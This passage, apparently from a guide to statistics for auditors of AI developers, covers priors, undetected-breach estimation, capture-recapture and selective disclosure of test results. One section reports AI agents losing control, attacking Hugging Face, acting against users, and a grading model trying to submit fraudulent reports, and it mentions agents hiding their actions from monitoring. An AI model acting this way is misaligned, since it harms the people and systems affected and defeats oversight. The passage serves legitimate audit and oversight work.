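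When an auditor takes over a developer that nobody has audited for three years, the model has separate probabilities for the developer being lax and for it having skipped a test. The prior for "lax" should stay where it was, because the lack of audits is no evidence that the developer is careful. But the probability of a skipped test should rise with the time since the last audit, because a strategic developer will have been more tempted to skip tests in the third year than in the first. To estimate that probability, the auditor needs a list of all past audits, including clean ones, since a list of findings alone doesn't show which years had no audit.

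### Rerunning the verdict

The auditor now has several candidates for each figure and no good reason to pick just one. It can keep a set of priors, run the calculation for each, and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose it thinks any prior for "lax" between 5% and 50% is defensible, and is unsure whether lax developers run 60% or 80% of their tests. Careful developers still run 95%. As before, the auditor will sign off if its probability that the developer is lax falls below 5%, and open a full investigation if it rises above 50%. The table gives this probability after two sets of evidence.

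| Prior for "lax" | Four clear records of tests (lax 60%) | Four clear records of tests (lax 80%) | One clear record of a skipped test (lax 60%) | One clear record of a skipped test (lax 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 47.1% | 30.8% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 11.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 6.4% | 17.7% | 77.4% | 63.2% |
| 50% | 13.7% | 33.5% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

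Four clear records justified signing off when the prior probability that a developer is lax was 20% and lax developers ran 60% of their tests. They don't justify it if the prior is 30%, or if it stays at 20% but lax developers run 80% of their tests. The decision to investigate after one skipped test is less sensitive to these figures, but it isn't justified at a prior of 10%, whether lax developers run 60% or 80% of their tests.

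The range itself is open to dispute, so the auditor should also report the prior at which each verdict changes. The odds for that prior are the odds at the threshold divided by the likelihood ratio. The threshold for signing off is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19 (0.053). If lax developers run 60% of their tests, four clear records have a likelihood ratio of (0.60/0.95)⁴, or 0.159. The verdict then changes at odds of 0.053/0.159 = 0.33, which is a prior of about 25%. If lax developers run 80% of their tests, it changes at 9%. An investigation after one skipped test needs a prior above 11% in the first case and above 20% in the second. Readers can compare these figures with their own estimates, and a developer that objects to the auditor's 20% can see whether the objection would change the result.

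More records can make a verdict hold across the auditor's whole range of priors. If lax developers run 60% of their tests, seven clear records would justify signing off at every prior up to 50%. If they run 80%, the auditor would need eighteen. Both figures assume that the records are independent and that the auditor chose them. No amount of evidence helps with a range that runs from 0 to 100%, because evidence cannot change a prior of 0 or 100%. The auditor therefore has to justify the ends of its range with the same kind of evidence it would need to justify a single prior.

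## Estimating how much goes undetected

Past findings alone can't give an auditor measured rates to replace the invented 95% and 60%, because audits miss an unknown number of breaches. Suppose past audits covered 100 of a developer's deployments and found five with a skipped test. The developer may have skipped tests in only those five deployments, in 10 deployments if the audits caught half, or in 40 if they caught one in eight.

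### Why a count of findings can't settle the matter

Write p for the occurrence probability of a breach and d for the detection probability. The chance that an audit of one deployment leads to a finding is p × d. If the audits are independent, the probability of k findings in n audits is

C(n, k) × (pd)ᵏ × (1 − pd)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k deployments out of n. Since p and d appear only as a product, every pair with the same product fits the count equally well. The likelihood ratio between "10% skipped, half caught" and "40% skipped, one in eight caught" is exactly 1, so the five findings do nothing to separate them. More audits don't help. Five hundred findings in 10,000 audits would show that the product is very close to 5%, but p could still be anything from 5% upwards.

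To go further, the auditor needs information about p or d alone. Suppose two examiners, Ann and Ben, divide the deployments between them at random. Ann finds a skipped test in 6% of hers and Ben in 3% of his. Their deployments should be similar, so Ann must catch about twice the share of skipped tests that Ben does. That still doesn't give p, because Ann may catch all of them (p = 6%) or only half (p = 12%). But if a better-equipped team redoes part of Ann's work and shows that she catches 75% of skipped tests, then p is 8% and Ben catches 37.5%.

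### Modelling the breach and the inspection together

Feinstein (1991) applied a more elaborate version of this to tax in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, using US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits of returns for 1982 and 1985. He calls this kind of model "detection controlled" and had introduced it in earlier work, including a 1989 paper on violations and inspections at American nuclear power plants. The same difficulty arises there, since a plant with few recorded violations may be well run or may have had inspectors who missed things.

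His tax model has two equations:

- amount evaded = x₁β₁ + ε₁, or zero if this is negative
- fraction detected = x₂β₂ + ε₂, cut off at 0 and 1

Here x₁ holds facts about the taxpayer, such as income, tax rate and whether they run a business or a farm. x₂ holds facts about the inspection, such as the examiner's grade, the complexity of the return and, for the 43 examiners in each year with at least 15 cases, who the examiner was. The β's are the effects of these facts, which the model estimates, and the ε's are random variation. The IRS sees only the amount evaded times the fraction detected. A return with no finding may therefore be honest, or dishonest with an examiner who found nothing, and its probability in the model is

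P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(nothing detected)

The model estimates detection from differences between examiners, because who examines a return shouldn't affect how much the taxpayer evaded before the examination. It estimates evasion from differences between taxpayers. This works only if the facts used to predict evasion differ from those used to predict detection. In an audit of AI developers, staff turnover might lead a team both to skip tests and to lose the records that would reveal it. The findings alone would then show only the combined effect of turnover on violations and their detection.

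Relative rates are easier to estimate than absolute ones. Feinstein gives an example in which the probability of evasion is p₀ times a factor for the taxpayer, and the probability of detection is q₀ times a factor for the examiner. The data then determine both factors and the product of p₀ and q₀, but not p₀ or q₀ separately. Models with other mathematical forms do give absolute levels, but partly because of the distribution assumed for the random variation. In practice, Feinstein explains, the model gives the highest detection rate to the best examiners in the data and measures the others against them. That top rate varied from about 75% to over 90% between versions of his model.

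On average, the examiners detected about half of the evasion in both years, so total evasion was 1.94 times what they found for 1982 and 1.96 times for 1985. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in findings as differences between taxpayers did. One reason for caution is that the model gave overstated deductions a slightly lower detection rate than hidden income, even though deductions leave a paper trail and ought to be easier to check. When Feinstein assumed that examiners caught every overstated deduction, total evasion rose to 2.01 times what they found for 1982 and 2.77 times for 1985, which would mean they detected only 36% of it in 1985.

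The IRS had derived its own multipliers differently, from a 1976 study in which a second group of examiners rechecked some audited returns using information records that the first group didn't normally have. The second group found a good deal more, so the IRS scaled up its ordinary findings by factors between 1.0 and 3.28, depending on the item. Its estimate of all unpaid tax for 1987 was $84.9 billion, against Feinstein's $83.7 billion. The agreement is encouraging, though both methods could miss income that appears in no record. For an auditor of AI developers, rechecking a sample of old audits is probably the better method, because it depends less on assumptions about statistical curves.

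Feinstein also assumes that examiners never report evasion that didn't happen. If audits sometimes report that a developer skipped a test it actually ran, the share of findings is no longer p × d and can even exceed p.

### Overlapping lists

Two incomplete lists can reveal how much both of them miss. Suppose a developer's own log has 20 incidents for a given year, an outside researcher's list has 15, and five incidents are on both. Of the researcher's 15 incidents, the developer had noticed five, or a third. If the developer notices a third of all incidents, its 20 imply a total of 60. In general,

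N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. The two lists together contain 30 different incidents, so the estimate is that another 30 are on neither. The method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, let them go, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. If there really are 60 incidents and the lists are independent, the overlap will be between three and seven about 89% of the time. An overlap of three would give an estimate of 100, and an overlap of seven would give 43.

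The larger worry is the assumption of independence, that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. This usually fails because some incidents are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose the 60 incidents consist of 20 serious and 40 minor ones. The developer logs 16 of the serious and four of the minor, the researcher lists 12 of the serious and three of the minor, and within each group the lists are independent. The lists still have 20 and 15 entries, but the expected overlap is now about 10, so the estimate is about 30, half the true number. Estimating the two groups separately would correct this in principle, but the expected overlap among the minor incidents is only 0.3, so there would usually be no overlap to calculate from.

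The estimate is also too low if the researcher copies from the developer's announcements. It is too high if the researcher leaves out incidents the developer has already announced, or if nobody realises that two differently worded entries describe the same event. An auditor can show how much this matters with an odds ratio, which is the odds that an incident in the developer's log is on the researcher's list, divided by the same odds for an incident not in the log. The number of incidents on neither list is then the odds ratio times 15 × 10 / 5, where 15 incidents appear only in the log, 10 only on the researcher's list and 5 on both.

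| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the lists avoid each other) | 15 | 45 |
| 1 (independent) | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 (the lists favour the same incidents) | 120 | 150 |

An auditor can't estimate the odds ratio from two lists alone and has to rely on knowledge of how people compiled them. With a third list, the auditor could estimate the dependence between each pair, but would have to make a further assumption about all three together. Adding more lists doesn't help the auditor count incidents that had no chance of getting onto any of them.

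### A sudden increase in scrutiny

Sometimes an outside event makes detection much more likely for some companies but not others. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses one such event, the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, they all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems. Journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) were also scrutinising these companies.

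Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the companies couldn't have behaved better in anticipation of it.

Suppose the same share of companies misbehaved in both groups. The share caught in each group is the share that misbehaved times the probability of detection. If the extra scrutiny caught all the misbehaviour among former Andersen clients, dividing the share caught among the other companies by the share caught among former Andersen clients gives the ordinary detection probability. The published figures imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to correct their published accounts for something other than clerical errors, against 117 of the 2,404 others (4.9%).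 Under these assumptions, the ordinary detection probability is 34%.

| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Estimated ordinary detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections of accounts | 168 | 34% |
| Lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because a new auditor is well placed to catch the problems they cover. Combining those rows gives their best estimate of the detection probability, 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. On average, 3.4% of large companies each year were committing alleged securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimated total, including undetected fraud, of about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. The fraud is only alleged because the companies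 settled the cases out of court, so nobody proved intent.

The method fails if Andersen's clients were worse companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud and accounting manipulation for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that they were. They then repeated the comparison for misconduct that came to light between 2004 and 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. The ratios were 98% for enforcement releases and 112% for corrected accounts, close to the 100% expected of similar companies. The ratio for lawsuits was a less reassuring 63%, but with only 53 cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

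The 33% estimate assumes that the extra scrutiny caught everything, which is surely false, so it overstates detection. If new auditors and journalists exposed only 80% of the misconduct at former Andersen clients, the ordinary detection probability would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. Scrutiny of other companies also rose after Enron, which pushes the estimate up further. So 33% is an upper limit on the detection probability, and 10% is a lower limit on the rate of fraud.

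If an audit also had a 33% chance of finding a skipped test, the auditor in the release-test example would need 13 clean audits to lower its belief in "lax" from 20% to below 5%, or 9 to 18 across the confidence interval. The chance is probably lower for AI developers, because the 33% reflects the efforts of auditors, regulators, analysts and lawyers who stand to earn a fee from a large company's fraud, and fewer people are looking for a skipped safety test inside an AI company. Among smaller listed companies, where lawyers have less to gain, Dyck and colleagues put the detection probability for securities lawsuits at 29% instead of 47%.

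### Three counts of AI incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A month later, California said in a lawsuit that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. In May, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

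Dividing 19 by 80 would give OpenAI's incident reporting rate, about 24%, only if all 19 were among the 80, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

The counts have different definitions. OpenAI's disclosure policy, as described in AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), covers incidents at every stage from development to public use, whether or not they harmed anyone. In one published case, a model cited a document it had created itself. In another, from October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. Neither is obviously a loss of control over an agent in testing. Sources also describe the 80 cases differently. The complaint refers to losing control of agents, while the attorney general's office has described the attack on Hugging Face as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard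 USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

The total also depends on what is counted. The state counts the Hugging Face attack as one incident, although it alleges that about 700 agents took part. Counting agents or affected organisations would give a very different total.

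The dates also differ. OpenAI's 19 cases run from January to 6 October 2026, and most happened in May or June. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR collected its 44 for an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March and covered agents at Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as OpenAI. The two lists would therefore share few entries even if both were thorough. If an auditor found one shared incident, the capture-recapture formula would give 19 × 44 / 1 = 836, a figure that mostly reflects the difference in dates and companies.

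The figure of 80 is a plaintiff's account of what the defendant told it, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI lab has the same problem. He also said, according to The Vanguard USA, that the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In the passages that The Vanguard USA and NPR quote, he does not dispute or explain the figure.

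Even a perfect match between the lists would not show how many incidents OpenAI missed. Let N be the number of incidents that happened, d the share OpenAI noticed, and r the share of those that it published. The published count is N × d × r, and the number OpenAI could admit to is N × d. Dividing the first by the second gives r, which measures the company's openness but not how well it monitors its own agents, which is d. If OpenAI noticed half of its incidents, 80 known cases would mean 160 in all, and if it noticed a third, 240.

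There are signs that d was low in the spring. In October, OpenAI added four June incidents, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. But an auditor can't infer a detection rate of one in four from this, because the 15 incidents OpenAI had already published may include some that it spotted quickly.

### Data that would allow an estimate

An estimate needs one definition of an incident, a fixed period and a count of agent runs to divide by. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has acknowledged that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that goes against what a model's developer or user wants). METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

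OpenAI may already have the data for something like the Andersen study. Forlini quotes the company as saying it has extended its misalignment monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic. If OpenAI ran the new monitoring over stored records from the spring, it could estimate what share of the incidents it had noticed at the time. Suppose the rerun found 120 incidents and OpenAI had noticed 40 of them. Its detection probability in the spring would then have been at most a third, because the rerun would also have missed some incidents.

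Comparing the number of incidents before and after the change would not work, because OpenAI also cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. Incidents may have become rarer just as they became easier to see. Comparing OpenAI with other developers is also flawed, because its own agents brought it under suspicion, whereas Andersen's other clients came under suspicion because of Enron. A longer list of incidents at OpenAI could therefore mean closer scrutiny, more incidents or both.

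An auditor could apply capture-recapture by comparing the developer's internal alerts with complaints from the owners of outside systems that its agents touched. Each entry would need a time and the system involved so that the auditor could match the two lists. It would also need to show how the developer first learned of the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, so counting that attack as the company's own detection would make its monitoring look better than it was. The estimate would cover only incidents that reached an outside system, because misbehaviour confined to the company's own systems could never appear on the outside list.

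Outside researchers could also search the records themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run automated classifiers over training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred. Like the second look at tax returns in the IRS study, the classifiers can find only what the records contain.

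An auditor can measure detection most directly by planting staged incidents in the traffic and counting how many the developer's monitoring flags. If it flags 30 out of 40, the detection probability for staged incidents is about 75%. Real incidents may be harder to catch, particularly if an agent is trying to hide what it does, so the auditor should treat the 75% as an upper limit. The auditor should also choose the staged incidents itself and not tell the monitoring team when they will come.

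## Allowing for the developer's choice of what to show

Even when a developer notices a failure and records it properly, it may choose which records the auditor sees. Every document it hands over can be genuine and still mislead, because the auditor learns from the choice of documents as well as from their contents. To allow for this, the auditor needs a view of the selection process, the rule that determines which facts reach it.

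### A clean run that the developer chose

Suppose a developer ran a safety test three times and exactly one run failed. The auditor considers each run equally likely to be the failure and picks run 1 to examine. Before the auditor can open that record, the developer volunteers the record of run 3, which is clean. How likely is it that run 2 failed?

This is the Monty Hall puzzle with test runs in place of doors. The developer may have a policy of always showing a clean run from the two the auditor didn't pick, choosing by coin toss if both are clean. Or the auditor may have drawn run 3 at random from those two and found it clean. The table gives the probability of each combination before the auditor sees any run.

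| Failed run | Run shown | Developer always shows a clean run | Auditor draws run 2 or 3 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (clean) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 3 (clean) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2 (failed) | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3 (clean) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 2 (clean) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3 (failed) | 0 | 1/6 |

Only the rows with a clean run 3 still count. Under the developer's policy, the probability that run 2 is the failure is (1/3) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 2/3. After a random draw, the probability is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/6) = 1/2. If the developer follows the policy and the auditor can open only one more record, the auditor should open run 2 rather than the run it first picked.

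The probability that run 2 failed also depends on how the developer chooses which run to show. Let q be the probability that it shows run 3 when runs 2 and 3 are both clean. If it shows run 3, the probability that run 2 failed is 1/(1 + q). A developer that always sends its latest clean run has q = 1, which gives 1/2. A developer that sends run 2 whenever it is clean has q = 0, so a clean run 3 proves that run 2 failed. If the developer instead ignores the auditor's pick and chooses at random from all the clean runs, including run 1, the probability is again 1/2.

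### When an auditor can take a document at face value

Grünwald and Halpern describe the mistake in such puzzles as working in too small a space. The "naive space" here has three states, one for each run that might have failed. The "sophisticated space" consists of the rows of the table, each of which pairs a state with what the auditor might see. Bayes' rule always gives the right answer in the sophisticated space. In the naive space, the auditor deletes the states that the document rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives 1/2 here whatever the developer's rule was.

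Statisticians call the condition under which the shortcut works "coarsening at random". A document must be equally probable in every state that it leaves possible:

P(document | s) = P(document | s′) for all such states s and s′

If the auditor sees that run 3 was clean, the failure could have been in run 1 or run 2. With the random draw, the auditor sees run 3 half the time in either case, so the condition holds. Under the developer's policy, the auditor sees run 3 half the time if run 1 failed and always if run 2 failed, so the condition fails.

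No policy of showing only clean runs can satisfy the condition for both possible documents. For it to hold for run 3, the developer would have to show run 3 every time run 1 failed. But then it would show run 2 only if run 3 had failed, so an auditor who saw a clean run 2 would be wrong to split its belief evenly. Grünwald and Halpern proved that the condition is guaranteed only if the possible documents never overlap, so that each state fits exactly one of them. A report that must name the month of the failure meets this requirement, but most of what a company might choose to send does not, because many different documents would be true at once.

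Another way to satisfy the condition matters more for audits. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure in which the observer chooses a sensor at random, without regard to the state of the world, and the sensor and the world together determine the reading. An auditor who draws record numbers at random follows this procedure, because the draw determines which record to open and the facts determine what is in it. The auditor may also discard some readings and draw again, as long as the overall chance of a discard is the same in every state of the world. Grünwald and Halpern proved that this extended procedure produces every case in which the condition holds, and no others.

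Missing records raise the same problem. In a drug trial that Grünwald and Halpern discuss, some patients drop out, and the analyst can't tell whether the drug would have affected them as it affected the rest. Suppose an auditor asks for 100 deployment logs and receives 80, of which 8 show a skipped test. If the missing logs resemble the others, the overall rate is 10%. The rate is 8% if every missing log is clean and 28% if every one shows a skipped test. The 80 logs can't show which is true. A theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins, which Grünwald and Halpern report, implies that no pattern in what an observer receives can refute coarsening at random. The auditor can instead calculate the rate under different assumptions about the missing logs. If they contain skipped tests at three times the rate of the logs received, the overall rate is 14%.

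### When the auditor doesn't know the rule

An auditor rarely knows q. One option is to report the whole range, which for a clean run 3 is from 1/2 to 1. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, instead look for the single figure that best protects against the worst possible rule for choosing what to show. They treat the update as a game in which one player chooses what to reveal to make prediction as hard as possible, and the other chooses probabilities to keep the expected penalty for bad predictions low. For Monty Hall, under two standard penalties, the answer is 1/3 for the door first picked and 2/3 for the other unopened door.

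These figures are robust because run 1 is the failure in a third of such cases, whatever the developer's habits. An auditor that always gives run 1 a probability of 1/3 therefore has the same expected penalty for every q.

Van Ommen and colleagues also use a fair die. Someone rolls it and can report that the result is in either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. After the first report, the naive probability of each number is 1/4. The robust probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a 3 or a 4 could also have led to the other report. An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a developer's statement that an incident involved "a coding agent or a research agent". Explanations that would have fitted a different statement equally well should get less weight. For some games, though, the two standard penalties lead to different robust answers.

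*Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) offers a quick check for an update rule. It defines a probability as "safe" for a purpose if predictions based on it turn out as good as the person making them expects, whichever of the possible truths holds. The weakest version requires the true average to lie between the lowest and highest figures the rule could give. The naive rule fails this check because it raises the auditor's probability for run 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 whether the developer sends a clean run 2 or a clean run 3. Since the developer always sends one or the other, the auditor would know in advance that its belief was going to rise, which cannot be right. Auditors can apply this test to any request by writing down the belief that each possible reply would lead to. If all of these lie on the same side of the present belief, the calculation has left out the selection process.

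Grünwald also shows that it can be reasonable to ignore a clue. Suppose an auditor knows that 90% of deployments were tested. It asks about one of them, and the legal department replies instead of an engineer. The auditor doesn't know whether lawyers reply more often about tested or untested deployments. If it allows for every possible connection between who replies and whether the test took place, the probability of a test could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the same would be true if an engineer had replied. Ignoring who replied and staying at 90% is safe for decisions whose stakes don't depend on who replied.

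That advice suits an auditor that doesn't know which conclusion a clue supports. The worst-case game is similarly cautious, but van Ommen and colleagues note that real senders rarely try to be as uninformative as possible, since a company is more likely to want to show its performance in the best light. An auditor that knows which conclusion the developer wants it to reach can use that knowledge.

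### What a developer's silence is worth

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out what a sceptical audience should conclude when an interested party keeps quiet. Suppose developers' test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer can prove its score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants the auditor's estimate to be as high as possible. If the auditor assumes that silent developers average 50, every developer with a higher score will publish it. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, then those above 12.5, and so on, until only a developer scoring 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) returns to the subject with examples such as a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime.

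Unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith traces this variant to a 1983 paper by Verrecchia. If publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, a developer with a score of t gains by publishing only if t − t/2 is more than 10, so developers scoring below 20 stay silent.

Silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result if the developer may have nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information whose release would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't be sure the managers have it. Jung and Kwon developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), which models investors who can't tell whether silent managers have bad information or none.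 In the same way, a developer that withholds a poor result can be mistaken for one that has no result.

On the 0 to 100 scale, let u be the chance that a developer has no score. The cut-off t is the score at which publishing and staying silent are equally good, so it equals the average of everyone who is silent, with the untested counted at 50. Solving for it gives

t = 100 × √u / (1 + √u)

Even a little doubt about whether a score exists lets developers hide many bad ones. If 1% of developers have no score, those with a score below 9 hide it. The cut-off rises to 24 if 10% have none, and to 41 if half have none.

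For an auditor who only wants to know whether a system is good or bad, the calculation is simpler. Suppose 20% of systems are bad, developers test good and bad systems equally often, and they publish only good results. A bad system always leads to silence. A good one leads to silence only if nobody tested it. If developers test 90% of systems, the probability that a silent developer's system is bad is

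0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

and if they test half, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

| Systems tested | Silent developer's system is bad | Silent developer is hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 90% | 71% | 64% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 10% | 22% | 2% |

The last column concerns the developer's conduct. At a 50% testing rate, silence is weak evidence of concealment, but in the other 83% of silent cases the developer didn't run the test. If it had promised to, that is a breach as well. (An inspector's silence is evidence about how often the inspector audits, as in the capacity trap.)

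A developer that wants to hide a bad result benefits if outsiders think it tests rarely or gets unclear results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether an unannounced result was bad or inconclusive, so they slightly overrate a poor product.

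### What people make of silence

These calculations assume an audience that reasons correctly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in a laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but they withheld more than full unravelling allows. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence.

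On the 0 to 100 scale, if an auditor treats silence as a score of 30, every developer below 30 will stay silent, and their true average will be 15. That average is always half the score the auditor assumes, so an auditor that keeps correcting its assumption will lower it until it reaches zero.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism where receivers had no repeated feedback. Auditors are usually in that position, because they seldom learn what a developer withheld. It would help them to record each time a developer disclosed nothing on a point, and what later came out about it.

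Partial disclosure can also mislead auditors. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could report on two attributes instead of one disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a report on only one, but the receivers didn't become more suspicious. A developer that publishes its cyberattack tests but not its biological weapons tests has shown that it can publish such results, so an auditor should ask why it didn't publish both.

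### The best three runs out of ten

A developer with many results can leave an auditor uninformed without staying silent. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who has N pieces of genuine but noisy evidence and can show at most K of them. In the equilibrium it analyses, the sender shows the K most favourable pieces. If K stays fixed and N grows large, the receiver learns nothing.

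Suppose a good system passes 90% of its test runs, a bad one passes 50%, and the runs are independent. The auditor initially believes there is a 20% chance that the system is bad. The developer shows only the passing runs.

| Runs the developer made | Belief in "bad" after one pass | Belief in "bad" after three passes |
|---|---|---|
| only the runs it shows | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 19.1% |
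| 50 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

If a developer shows three passes, they are strong evidence that the system is good if the developer made three runs, but almost no evidence if it made ten, because even a bad system passes at least three runs out of ten 95% of the time. If the auditor initially thinks three runs and ten runs are equally likely, the three passes lower its probability that the system is bad only to 13.4%, and raise its probability that the developer made ten runs to 62%.

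Farina and colleagues ran the game with senders who could show up to K pieces of evidence (1 or 3) out of the N they had (K, 10 or 50). When senders could show everything they had, they often hid unfavourable evidence. When they had more than they could show, they switched to showing the most favourable. Receivers became more sceptical as N rose, but they still guessed too high. Their errors were about as large for selected evidence as for concealed evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common. A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", didn't show the flattering evidence they had when the truth was unfavourable, but an auditor shouldn't count on a developer behaving this way. The players also knew N, which an auditor often doesn't, so real audiences may do worse.

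A genuine, reassuring document can count against the developer. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, find that evidence may mislead a court when the party producing it has private knowledge that is strong relative to the evidence's face value. Suppose 60% of careful developers and 30% of lax ones have a tidy month of logs, so that at face value such logs favour "careful" by two to one. Careful developers with tidy logs volunteer them 30% of the time, while lax ones, who know they need to impress, do so 90% of the time. The auditor then receives tidy logs from 18% of careful developers and 27% of lax ones. If it initially thought there was a 20% chance that the developer was lax, receiving tidy logs should raise that estimate to 27%.

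### Fixing the selection process in advance

An auditor can try to remove the developer's choice of what to show. Requiring a fixed number of results does little because, as Farina and colleagues point out, it prevents only concealment, which hardly occurs when the developer has many results to pick from. They also expect a direct ban on selective disclosure to be unenforceable, because selection is hard to detect. They warn that indirect measures can backfire.

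In pre-registration, the developer tells the auditor before testing which tests it will run, how many times, and by what date. The auditor then knows that a result should exist. In the example with 20% bad systems, this puts the auditor in the top row of the table, where a developer that reports nothing must have either got a bad result or broken its promise to test. However, a developer can still test in private first and register only the tests it expects to pass.

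A mandatory log shows the auditor whether three passes came from three runs or from ten, provided that the testing software records every run, including those stopped early, and the developer can't edit the entries afterwards. The log doesn't have to contain the results, so a developer has little reason to object that it reveals secrets.

An auditor that has the list of runs can draw its own sample. If it draws three of the ten runs at random and all three passed, its belief in "bad" falls from 20% to 4.1%, the same as if the developer had made only three runs. Even if the developer would have chosen the same three records, they are much stronger evidence when drawn at random, because the selection doesn't depend on what they contain. The auditor has to draw without warning after the log is complete, or the developer can prepare the runs it expects to show. A developer that negotiates which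 runs are open to the draw regains some control over which runs the auditor sees. The next section discusses how much access to insist on.

### Good reasons to withhold

Developers object that silence often has an innocent explanation. A published test result might show an attacker which safeguards fail, or show a competitor how a system works, and California's law allows redactions for such reasons. Excellent companies may also keep quiet because they don't need to prove their quality. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study of restaurant hygiene ratings in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their ratings, while those just below them did, to stand out from the worse ones.

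The objection is sound, and the auditor can include it in the calculation. In the case where developers test 90% of systems, suppose they also withhold 30% of their good results for innocent reasons. The probability that a good system leads to silence rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The probability that the system is bad, given silence, falls from 71% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37) = 40%. If developers withhold 60% of good results, it falls to 28%. The dispute is then about the share of good results that developers withhold, and a developer can support its figure with past cases where it withheld a result that turned out to be good.

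The auditor should accept a reason for silence as innocent only if it would apply whatever the test result was. Calling a result proprietary is not enough, because a failed safety test that would frighten off customers can be proprietary too. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of a firm's cash flows, which covers that test as well as a trade secret. The developer can show that its reason doesn't depend on the result by listing, before it runs any tests, the ones whose results it will keep secret. Silence about those tests then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the auditor's belief stays at 20%.

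If there is no such list, the auditor can compare how the developer treated similar results. Suppose it published nine passes on the same test, then withheld the tenth result, citing security. Attackers would have learned little more from a tenth pass, so unless the test changed, security probably doesn't explain why the developer withheld the result.

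## Choosing the access that can settle the question

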